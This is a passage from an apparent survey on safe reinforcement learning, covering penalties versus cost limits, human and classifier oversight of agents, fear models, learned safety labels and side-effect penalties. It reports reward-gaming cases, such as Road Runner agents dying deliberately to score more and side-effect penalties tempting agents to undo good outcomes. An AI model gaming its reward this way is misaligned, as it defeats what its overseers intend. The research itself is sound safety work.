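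Fixed penalties can also fail when the designer wants a single predictable route. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, shows that a fixed penalty can miss some trade-offs between a goal and a constraint. For example, suppose the jump in the platform level fails 1% of the time, and so returns 9.4 before any penalty, while a third route fails 0.5% of the time and returns 8.5. A designer who accepts a 0.5% risk should choose the third route over the detour, which returns 8. But no penalty gives the third route the highest return. The jump has the highest return when the penalty is below 140, and the detour does when it is above 140. At 140, both return 8 and the third route returns 7.8.

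### Cost limits and the Lagrange multiplier

The alternative is to leave harm out of the reward and limit it separately. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit d to the usual model. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

If a fatal accident has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of an accident. The designer can then specify the accepted risk directly as a cost limit, for example d = 0.01. Changing the reward for speed would change how large a penalty must be to be sufficient, but it would not change this limit.

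A limit on average cost can allow rare but serious harm. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine of every ten episodes and 50 in the other has an average cost of 5, so it meets a limit of 5. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) describes stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, that probability is 10% in this example. Another kind limits the average excess over the threshold, which is 4.5 here because one episode in ten exceeds it by 45.

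Most algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, but one that the program adjusts during training. They give the agent the objective

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here η is a learning rate. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such programs usually learn two value functions, one for future reward and one for future cost.

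This procedure doesn't remove the tie that Massiani and colleagues describe. Suppose the platform level has only the detour and the 1% jump, and the limit is 0.5%. With λ at 0, the agent always jumps, its cost is 0.01, and λ rises. When λ passes 140, the agent switches to the detour, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls again. The average over training can meet the limit, but a policy saved at any one point may jump every time. Neural networks change their behaviour more gradually, which softens the switching but may not end it.

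Researchers have tried to make the multiplier steadier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. The simple update responds only to accumulated excess cost, while the controller also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the penalty before many violations accumulate. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for any fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ, so the exact solution jumps between extremes. The paper adds a squared term to make the multiplier respond smoothly.

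### How penalties and cost limits compare in tests

Massiani and colleagues cite the original Safety Gym benchmark (2019) as evidence that penalties can outperform algorithms built for constraints, such as CPO, which is designed to keep every policy update within the cost limit. But the penalised agents in that benchmark used Lagrange multipliers, which adjust the penalty during training to meet the limit. The result supports this kind of adjustment, but is little evidence about choosing a penalty in advance.

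The experiments on HASARD, the set of tasks based on Doom, directly compare three agents. One had the cost subtracted from its reward at a fixed rate, PPOLag used the simple multiplier update, and PPOPID used the engineering controller. The table shows average reward and cost on the easiest level.

| Task | Cost budget | Fixed penalty: reward / cost | PPOLag: reward / cost | PPOPID: reward / cost |
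|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 7.5 / 52.4 | 9.0 / 49.8 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 |

The fixed penalty was too mild in Collateral Damage and too severe in Armament Burden, where the agent used less than a tenth of its budget and gave up reward. In Remedy Rush, the agent did worse than PPOPID on both measures. A better rate for each task might have closed some of these gaps, but the designer would have had to find it. PPOLag stayed near the budget but often slightly above it, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the constant adjustment of its multiplier. When they tightened the budget, PPOLag's reward fell, though not always in proportion.

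Penalties can work well if the agent observes how much of its cost limit it has used. Jiang and colleagues, who penalise only episodes that exceed the limit, tested their method on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 15. It earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, while two other constrained methods, CUP and FOCOPS, met it with lower rewards.

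Penalising only the routes that exceed a cost limit can make the safe route better at a lower penalty rate. For example, with a limit of 4, an agent might choose between a risky route with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a safe route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. A Lagrange multiplier penalises the cost of both routes, so it must exceed 2.5 before the safe route is better. If only the risky route is penalised, any rate above 1 is enough.

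Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that adjustable penalties still need tuning, though less than fixed ones. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that a poorly chosen learning rate for the multiplier can make training unstable in PPOLag and similar methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that both simple and PID Lagrangian methods need new settings for each environment, and proposes a controller that estimates disturbances and corrects for them during training.

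Fixed penalties are still hard to choose. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their record of earlier episodes, without further training. To compare a fixed multiplier fairly with an adaptive one, the researchers tried eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000. They looked for the value that gave the fewest violations without clearly reducing the return. In CarGoal, a navigation task, every value clearly reduced the return, so they used 0.3, which reduced it least.

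In a small Frozen Lake world, however, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* found that a penalty worked about equally well across several orders of magnitude once it was large enough to meet the limit. The Lagrangian method used for comparison kept oscillating around the limit, even after tuning. But the agent only had to spread its visits over the grid, and avoiding the holes barely interfered with this. A penalty is much harder to set when the dangerous route also earns more reward.

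*FAITH* (2026) points out that penalties, multipliers and methods that alternate between improving reward and reducing cost all require one policy to learn both aims, and that an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task. *FAITH* instead optimizes the task policy for reward and applies a safety filter to the actions the agent carries out.

### Is a cost limit any easier to specify?

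A cost limit requires a cost function and a number, and either can be wrong. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prefer a penalty partly for this reason. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that an arbitrary cost function can lead to unexpected behaviour and that the limit is hard to choose by intuition. They mention researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was normal.

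A designer can set the cost to 1 at every step where the agent does a specified thing, such as standing in lava, and to 0 at every other step. The average cost is then the fraction of steps spent in lava, so "stay out of lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the 0 and the 1.

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it would be to get the same behaviour from penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward:

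- With the marker alone, all seven agents met the requirement, and many also reached the goal efficiently.
- With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well.
- With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

A finer search might have found a good combination, but each attempt took three million training steps, and each added requirement multiplies the number of combinations. With cost limits, each requirement has its own multiplier, and the program adjusts them together. However, if the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a requirement, that requirement's multiplier can grow so large that it destabilises training. Roy and colleagues therefore scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. They also require a minimum success rate on the main task, since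 the other requirements could otherwise outweigh it.

A per-step accident rate can be misleading when the unsafe state ends the episode. If an agent falls into lava on the last step of every 100-step episode, it spends only 1% of its steps in lava. It therefore meets a requirement to be safe on 99% of steps, although it dies every time. The designer should instead limit the share of episodes that end in a fatal event.

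A limit stated as a rate is easier to discuss than a penalty because people outside the project can understand it and compare it with accident records, as Knox and colleagues did for driving. Someone still has to decide which events count and what rate is acceptable. The indifference point of an ordinary reward function is also an accident rate, but the designer can use it only to check the exchange rate. It doesn't make the agent keep to that accident rate.

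### Keeping to the limit during training

A multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent learns by causing some of the harm the limit is meant to prevent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms for constrained tasks are safe only once training has converged. The paper's method is designed to keep the expected cost within the limit in every training episode.

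The program learns a model of how the agent's actions affect the world and draws many versions of it that are consistent with the data so far. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost is below the limit by some margin in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to accurate, so the real expected cost is very likely to be within the limit. The agent also has to try actions whose results are uncertain, unless its current policy is informative enough. As data accumulates, the versions become more alike, and the program can accept policies it would have rejected earlier.

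The guarantee holds only if the designer starts with a model whose error has a known bound and at least one policy that is safe in every case that bound allows. Vignola and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary, because without it nobody could certify even the first action as safe.

They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car began with a policy learned from recorded driving. Over three runs, it improved on that policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. The car used an ensemble of neural networks, which the formal proof does not cover. The proof also covers only the expected cost, so even where it applies, a single episode can end in a crash.

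## Learning from penalties, and having people supply the labels

The race car stayed within its cost limit during training because it started with a policy learned from recorded driving. An agent that starts with only a reward function lacks this protection, however large the penalty. The theorems on sufficient penalties apply to the optimal policy, which the agent would follow after it finished learning, so they don't limit how many accidents it has before then.

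*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many accidents a simulated car had while training in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast circles inside a square wall. One agent received no penalty for an accident, but the accident ended its episode, so it lost any reward it could still have earned. This agent had new accidents less often as it improved, but only because it had learned from the many it had already had.

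Another agent used a safety filter during training, which works like the shields for Atari games. Before each move, the filter simulated the proposed action followed by a series of emergency actions, and replaced the proposed action if the car could not then stop. This agent had no accidents in five training runs on each task, and its final return was at least as high. The researchers had trained parts of the filter beforehand in a simulator, and the accident count excludes that stage.

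Oh and colleagues also prove that an agent trained with a filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the filter replaces only unsafe actions and stays in place after training. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) takes a related approach by confining learning to states the designer already knows to be safe, though in practice it still allows a small probability of leaving them.

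### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Where no program can tell which actions are dangerous, a person may be able to. Saunders and colleagues tested this in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner, with the catastrophes they had chosen for each game. Their method had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt.
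2. The program stored each state and proposed action with a label for whether the researcher had blocked it. The team trained an image classifier on these labels and set its threshold so that it would sooner block a harmless action than allow a catastrophic one.
3. The classifier took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

A comparison group had the same human oversight at the start, but after that nobody blocked its actions, and it only received penalties for catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the agents achieved in an episode, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger. An agent could therefore never gain by causing a catastrophe and collecting reward afterwards.

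The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames without oversight to one per 10,000. Agents that received only penalties had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, which had more than 10,000 in each game. But the penalized agents' catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games, and they learned more slowly and scored lower than the agents whose actions the classifier blocked.

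The Space Invaders result is weak evidence against large penalties, because the agent never received one. Its learning algorithm, a version of DQN, clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty of 1,000 would become a penalty of 1, which the agent could make up by scoring once. The Pong and Road Runner agents used A3C without clipping, so their penalties kept their full size.

### Why the Pong agent kept going back

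In Pong, the agent gave up almost nothing by avoiding the forbidden zone, and the penalty was larger than anything it could win. Yet it kept entering the zone, for two likely reasons. A3C samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so the agent might have entered by chance. Further training might also have been undoing what the agent had learned.

To find out which, Saunders and colleagues switched the agent's random choice and its learning on and off separately. In each case, they counted how often the agent tried to enter the zone while the classifier was blocking its actions.

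| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness raised the rate of catastrophic attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, so chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning alone cut the rate by three-quarters, and removing the randomness as well brought it to zero. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

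The researchers concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain how this undoes a penalty. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states. Once the agent avoids the unsafe states, they disappear from its training data, and updates made for other situations gradually change its estimates for the unsafe states too. This doesn't happen to an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state, as in the lava grid, because practice in one square doesn't change the estimates for the others.

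A store of past experience only delays this. If the store holds the last million steps and the agent goes a million steps without a catastrophe, the store no longer contains any examples of one. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this either, because its size makes no difference once the examples are gone.

The last row of the table suggests a simple remedy for agents that can stop learning: freezing the policy after training. The designer would have to choose carefully which version of the policy to freeze, since the probability of a catastrophic action was sometimes as high as 30%. An agent that keeps learning during use needs something to keep blocking its catastrophic actions. In Pong, the classifier could do this for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by one that used a different learning algorithm, and by one that the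 researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

### The agent that died on purpose

Road Runner was harder because the agent was rewarded for causing the catastrophe. The bird can easily outrun the coyote on Level 1, but dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level earns more points than moving on to Level 2. Agents without oversight learn to die deliberately and never reach Level 2.

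The first classifier kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. But it failed to recognise some deaths, and the death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

Saunders and colleagues looked for labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Even at the lower rate, there would be about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames, which is far too many if each death is supposed to be unacceptable.

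### What the labels cost

The researchers estimated the labour with a simple formula:

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average. The person saw 166 observations for each catastrophic one, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of labeling.

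The number of observations per catastrophe was low at first because an agent new to Pong constantly tries to enter the zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and the number rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent already trained on a similar game, they would have had to watch it for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds to collect the same examples for the classifier. This is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

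Some catastrophes are rare because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, a designer might want to forbid walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues thought an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds a frame, watching them would take two and a half years.

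Today's agents may explore such a game much faster, but the formula still applies, and a better agent can make the labelling take longer because it learns quickly to avoid danger and so provides few dangerous examples. The researchers therefore suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar place, but the program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The time per label is harder to reduce, since the researchers doubt that anyone can judge an observation in less than a tenth of a second.

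### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues addressed forgetting by training a second neural network to recognize danger from stored examples. This "fear model", F, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones in the episode as safe. It trains F on equal numbers of each, even if the agent has not had an accident for a million steps.

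The program subtracts the danger estimate from the usual Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, the middle term is the discounted estimate for the best next action, and λ sets how much the danger counts. If λ is 0.5 and the fear model gives the new state an 80% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the target falls by 0.4. This penalty applies when the agent enters a dangerous state, so the agent is warned before a catastrophe and continues to be reminded of it afterwards.

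The researchers first tested the method on Adventure Seeker, a game they invented. A player moves left or right on a hill, the reward grows with height, and going too far in either direction means a fall. An ordinary DQN agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began to move right wherever it was and fell repeatedly. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. Replaying the recorded falls more often is a more obvious remedy for forgetting, but it did not help, so the fear model's early warning seems to have mattered as well.

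The fear radius must be long enough to include states from which the agent can still escape, or the penalty comes too late. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the researchers began with a short radius. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall, so they changed the radius to 20.

They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than ordinary DQN. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often, possibly because it had found a way to exchange lives for points. Enough reward can outweigh a danger estimate that is included in the reward as a penalty.

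Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, the method reduces the average reward by at most λε. For the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and an ε of 1%, this limit is a negligible 0.005. For Adventure Seeker, where λ was 40, the same ε allows a loss of 0.4 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks in which good performance means working close to danger, such as their example of a robot barber rewarded for a closer shave.

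### Imagined failures

A fear model needs real catastrophes to learn from. An agent that can predict the results of its actions may need fewer, because it can fail in its predictions instead. Thomas and colleagues, whose formula for the penalty assumes that failure soon follows a dead end, built such an agent:

1. A random policy collects some initial experience with the robot.
2. Several neural networks learn from this experience to predict the next state and reward.
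3. The program picks states that the robot has really visited and simulates ten steps from each, using one of the networks at random for every step.
4. If a simulated state is unsafe, the agent incurs the penalty, just as it would for a real fall.
5. The agent learns from a mixture of about 10% real and 90% simulated steps, then controls the robot for another episode, and the networks learn from the result.

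The robots were simulated, and the researchers counted only falls that happened in the simulator, not those in the agent's predictions. Their agent had far fewer violations than four methods with no predictive model, though part of this advantage probably came from needing less practice. A fairer comparison is with the same program without a penalty, which learned about as fast but had more violations. Prediction alone was therefore not enough to get violations this low, and the agent also had to lose reward for the failures it predicted.

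When the researchers fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower progress on the task. No setting eliminated violations, because the random policy falls before the networks have learned anything, and the networks cannot predict failures unlike any in their data. The method therefore reduces accidents during training but does not meet the standard of Saunders and colleagues, who wanted an agent to learn without any accidents.

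The method also requires a function that can label any state, including one that exists only in a prediction. For a robot that must not fall over, the function can check the height and angle of the robot's body. No such check exists for whether a car has frightened a cyclist, so a person or another program has to supply the labels.

### Labels from demonstrations and comparisons

One source of labels is a record of people doing the task safely. Suppose that every experienced player of the small platform level takes the detour, which returns 8, although a successful jump returns 9.5. A program can infer that something is wrong with the jump, but only if it is given the task reward, which describes what the players were trying to achieve. Without it, the program couldn't distinguish players who are avoiding the pit from players who prefer the detour for some other reason. *Implicit Safety Alignment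 from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume access to the task reward behind the demonstrations.

Demonstrations also leave it unclear whether an action that nobody took is dangerous or merely unusual. An agent that avoids all such actions will be safe but can't do better than its demonstrators. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) give each action a single value that combines its expected reward with an estimate of its safety. The agent can then depart from the demonstrations when the expected reward is high enough, at the risk of taking some unsafe actions.

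People can also compare two recordings and choose the safer one. The usual statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that they choose correctly more often when the recordings differ more in cost. If one recording has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 2, the model predicts that people will choose the safer one about 73% of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) changes this model because the standard version tends to underestimate costs when a few recordings are far worse than the rest. The new method assumes that human judgements contain no noise or inconsistency, which the paper lists as a limitation.

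Experiments often avoid human error by having the simulator supply the labels. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), the labels come from the benchmark's own cost function, so labelling mistakes don't affect the test of the algorithm. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show how well they would work with real people, who sometimes mislabel. In Road Runner, a few wrong labels made the death rate twenty times higher.

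### Yes-or-no labels and takeovers

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, ask the labeller only to judge whether a whole recording was acceptable, not to mark where it went wrong. A neural network learns to estimate, after each step, the probability that the recording is still acceptable. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one. A drop from 0.95 to 0.94 gives a cost of 0.01, and a further drop to 0.10 on the next step gives a cost of 2.24. Any standard method for cost limits can use these numbers.

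In their main comparison, the simulator again supplied the labels. With between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled recordings, the agents kept their average cost within the hidden limit in all eight simulated tasks. A simpler network that was also not given the cost or its limit used 6,000 or 12,000 recordings and met the limit in only three tasks. In one small test, a human labeller judged whether a running robot fell within 150 steps, and 100 labels per training run were enough to give a higher rate of safe episodes than the alternatives.

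Labelling several thousand recordings is still a lot of work. At 20 seconds each, 4,000 would take 22 hours, five times as long as the labelling in Pong. People also judge each recording after it is finished, too late to prevent any harm in it, so this method makes the trained agent safer but doesn't protect anyone during training.

By taking over from a robot, a person can prevent harm and supply a label at the same time. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward. It also notes that operators of such systems generally still have to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction, much as the researchers did in Pong. *UniIntervene++* gives most of this work to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

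Engineers can sometimes replace the person who labels states with a simulation. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) considers robots for which nobody can write down what leads to a failure, such as flipping over or breaking a motor, but a simulator can show whether a failure happens. The aim is a labelling function that never labels an unsafe state as safe, even if it labels some safe states as unsafe. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a labeller can be right about most states and still miss nearly every unsafe one.

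### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. It could label millions of frames. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such models could classify situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, using 34,912 frames recorded by moving robots. The researchers took the correct answers mainly from measured distances to people and obstacles.

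The best model was right 73.4% of the time. Since 71.6% of the frames were safe, a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about where danger begins. The correct label changed to "unsafe" at 0.6 metres for one robot, 0.5 for another and 0.35 for the third. The models' instructions mentioned only "extreme proximity", because exact distances would have revealed the labelling rule. A designer who wants a particular boundary could state it. The models were also small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had no training for this task, so the results are a poor guide to the largest models.

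Farooq and colleagues also checked whether a model answered "potentially unsafe" before an unsafe event occurred. Some configurations gave a warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events, but a model that warned all the time would have done so before all 86. A warning counted as useful if it left the robot time to brake and came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. By this measure, the best configuration gave 19 useful warnings, warned too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and missed 7.

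A labeller that is unreliable on single frames might still provide a useful training signal on average. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a driving agent using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. The agent earned a small bonus when the scene matched descriptions of good driving. A Lagrange multiplier set the penalty on the agent's cost, and matches with descriptions of danger could raise that penalty. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the cost exceeded four times the limit.

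| Driving task | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement on the hard task is probably real but may have little to do with recognising danger. With CLIP, 29% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% without it, so some agents may have driven less. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming looked at the 40 steps before each collision and found that no CLIP score rose as the car approached the barrier. The danger scores also had almost no effect on the multiplier.

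Detectors trained on hazards do better. *WAtcher* (2026) describes one for robot arms that learns from hazards generated and labeled by a program. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on hazardous cases and its accuracy on safe cases, so always answering "safe" scores 50%. Using only the current camera views, the detector scored 75.6% and 72.1% on two test sets. When it also used a prediction of the proposed action's outcome, it scored 81.0% and 77.4%.

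If the detector classified 81% of hazardous cases and 81% of safe cases correctly, it would miss about one hazard in five. If one moment in a hundred were hazardous, it would give about 23 false alarms for every hazard it caught. A designer can lower the threshold to miss fewer hazards, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, but the robot will stop even more often when there is no hazard.

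## Outcomes the designer did not list

The robot-arm detector learned from hazards that a program generated, so someone had already decided what counted as a hazard. An agent may also cause harms nobody thought of. A harm without a label has no effect on the reward, so the agent will cause it whenever that saves a step.

Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes a cleaning robot that smashes an expensive vase because the vase stands in its shortest path. The designer could list the vase and every other object in the room as things the robot must not harm, but the list would still omit the cat and any guest who arrives later. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) argue in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent's side effects, the unintended changes it makes to its surroundings, tend to outnumber those a designer could list.

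The designer also has to write the list before knowing what the agent will be able to do. Few people would expect an agent to die on purpose to gain points, as the Road Runner agents did. As an agent becomes more capable through training, it can reach more states, and some of them may involve harms the list leaves out.

### How lists fail

Some hazards never appear in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a program to recognise these kinds of terrain and bases the reward on its output. When the robot later comes to lava, the program's output is arbitrary because it was not trained on lava, and lava may earn as much reward as dirt. The CoinRun agents that fell on new levels had trained with a penalty for lava, but Alice's robot had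 no such penalty and had never encountered lava.

Other harms don't end the episode. In SafeLife, the agent adds and removes living cells on a grid, where patterns of cells grow, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It earns 3 points for each cell it adds to a blue goal square and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect the reward. If the agent breaks one on its way past, the damage may spread, but the episode continues and the agent can still earn all the points in the level.

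On static test levels, an agent trained on reward alone completed 76% of the removal task and caused 27% of the maximum possible damage to the green patterns. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agent learned to focus on its goals. After that, it became more efficient but no safer. The green patterns stand for all the harms a designer might forget, so Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to penalise damage to them specifically during training.

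A designer may also label a warning sign instead of the harm itself. In another of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. On a new map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. If the reward depends on the second sensor, the robot heads for the lava. The designer could not have noticed the problem in training, because rewarding the sensor reading and rewarding the terrain led to the same behaviour.

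Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends can produce the worst possible behaviour. In their example, an agent starts in a waiting state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. Once it leaves, the agent passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, say 100, and returns to the waiting state. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

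Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. A round trip earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step.

The theorem covers only this small example, but one of the rewards that Folkers tried in Super Mario Bros had a similar flaw. It mainly rewarded the agent for keeping its distance from Goombas, which was only a means of getting further in the game. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier of two linked states. This is sound when gravity links them, as with the robot on the shelf, but riskier when the link is a sensor reading that the agent could change without preventing the harm.

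Labeling an outcome unsafe can be correct in one context and wrong in another. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the robot's task. A strict rule against irreversible actions would stop the second robot from making the omelette, however large the reward.

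### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as a complete definition. The robot also needs to know which environments the designer had in mind. Their method, inverse reward design, has four steps:

1. The program works out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward.
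2. It considers many candidates for the true reward and calculates how highly each one rates that behaviour.
3. It gives more probability to candidates that rate the behaviour highly, compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.
4. In a new environment, the robot chooses a route that does well even under the worst of a sample of probable candidates.

The second and third steps rely on a model of the designer's mistakes. The probability that a designer with a given true reward would write a particular reward function is proportional to

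e^(βU)

where U is the true reward the robot would earn in training by following the written function, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose three candidate reward functions differ only in the reward for lava, which is −10, 0 or +10. No training map contains lava, so all three give the robot's training behaviour the same reward and are equally probable. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive straight through it. A cautious robot that assumed the worst of the three values, −10, would go round.

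The researchers tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had only 50 numerical measurements of each square and no lava detector. The designer's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava in far fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

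Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. If the training rooms contained vases and the designer forgot to penalise breaking them, the program would treat the robot's path through them as evidence that the designer approved. The method therefore protects against hazards that were absent from training, but not those in the training environment that the designer overlooked.

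Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. The experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of the measurements. The researchers also had to solve a planning problem for each candidate, which is slow in larger environments.

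### Penalising change without naming the harm

Another approach is to penalise the agent for changing the world, whatever the change. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward as

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The omelette is still possible, because a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

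The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one small test environment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent removed the dish so that nobody could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing all along, the agent may undo its own good work. In another environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed because that is what would have happened without the agent.

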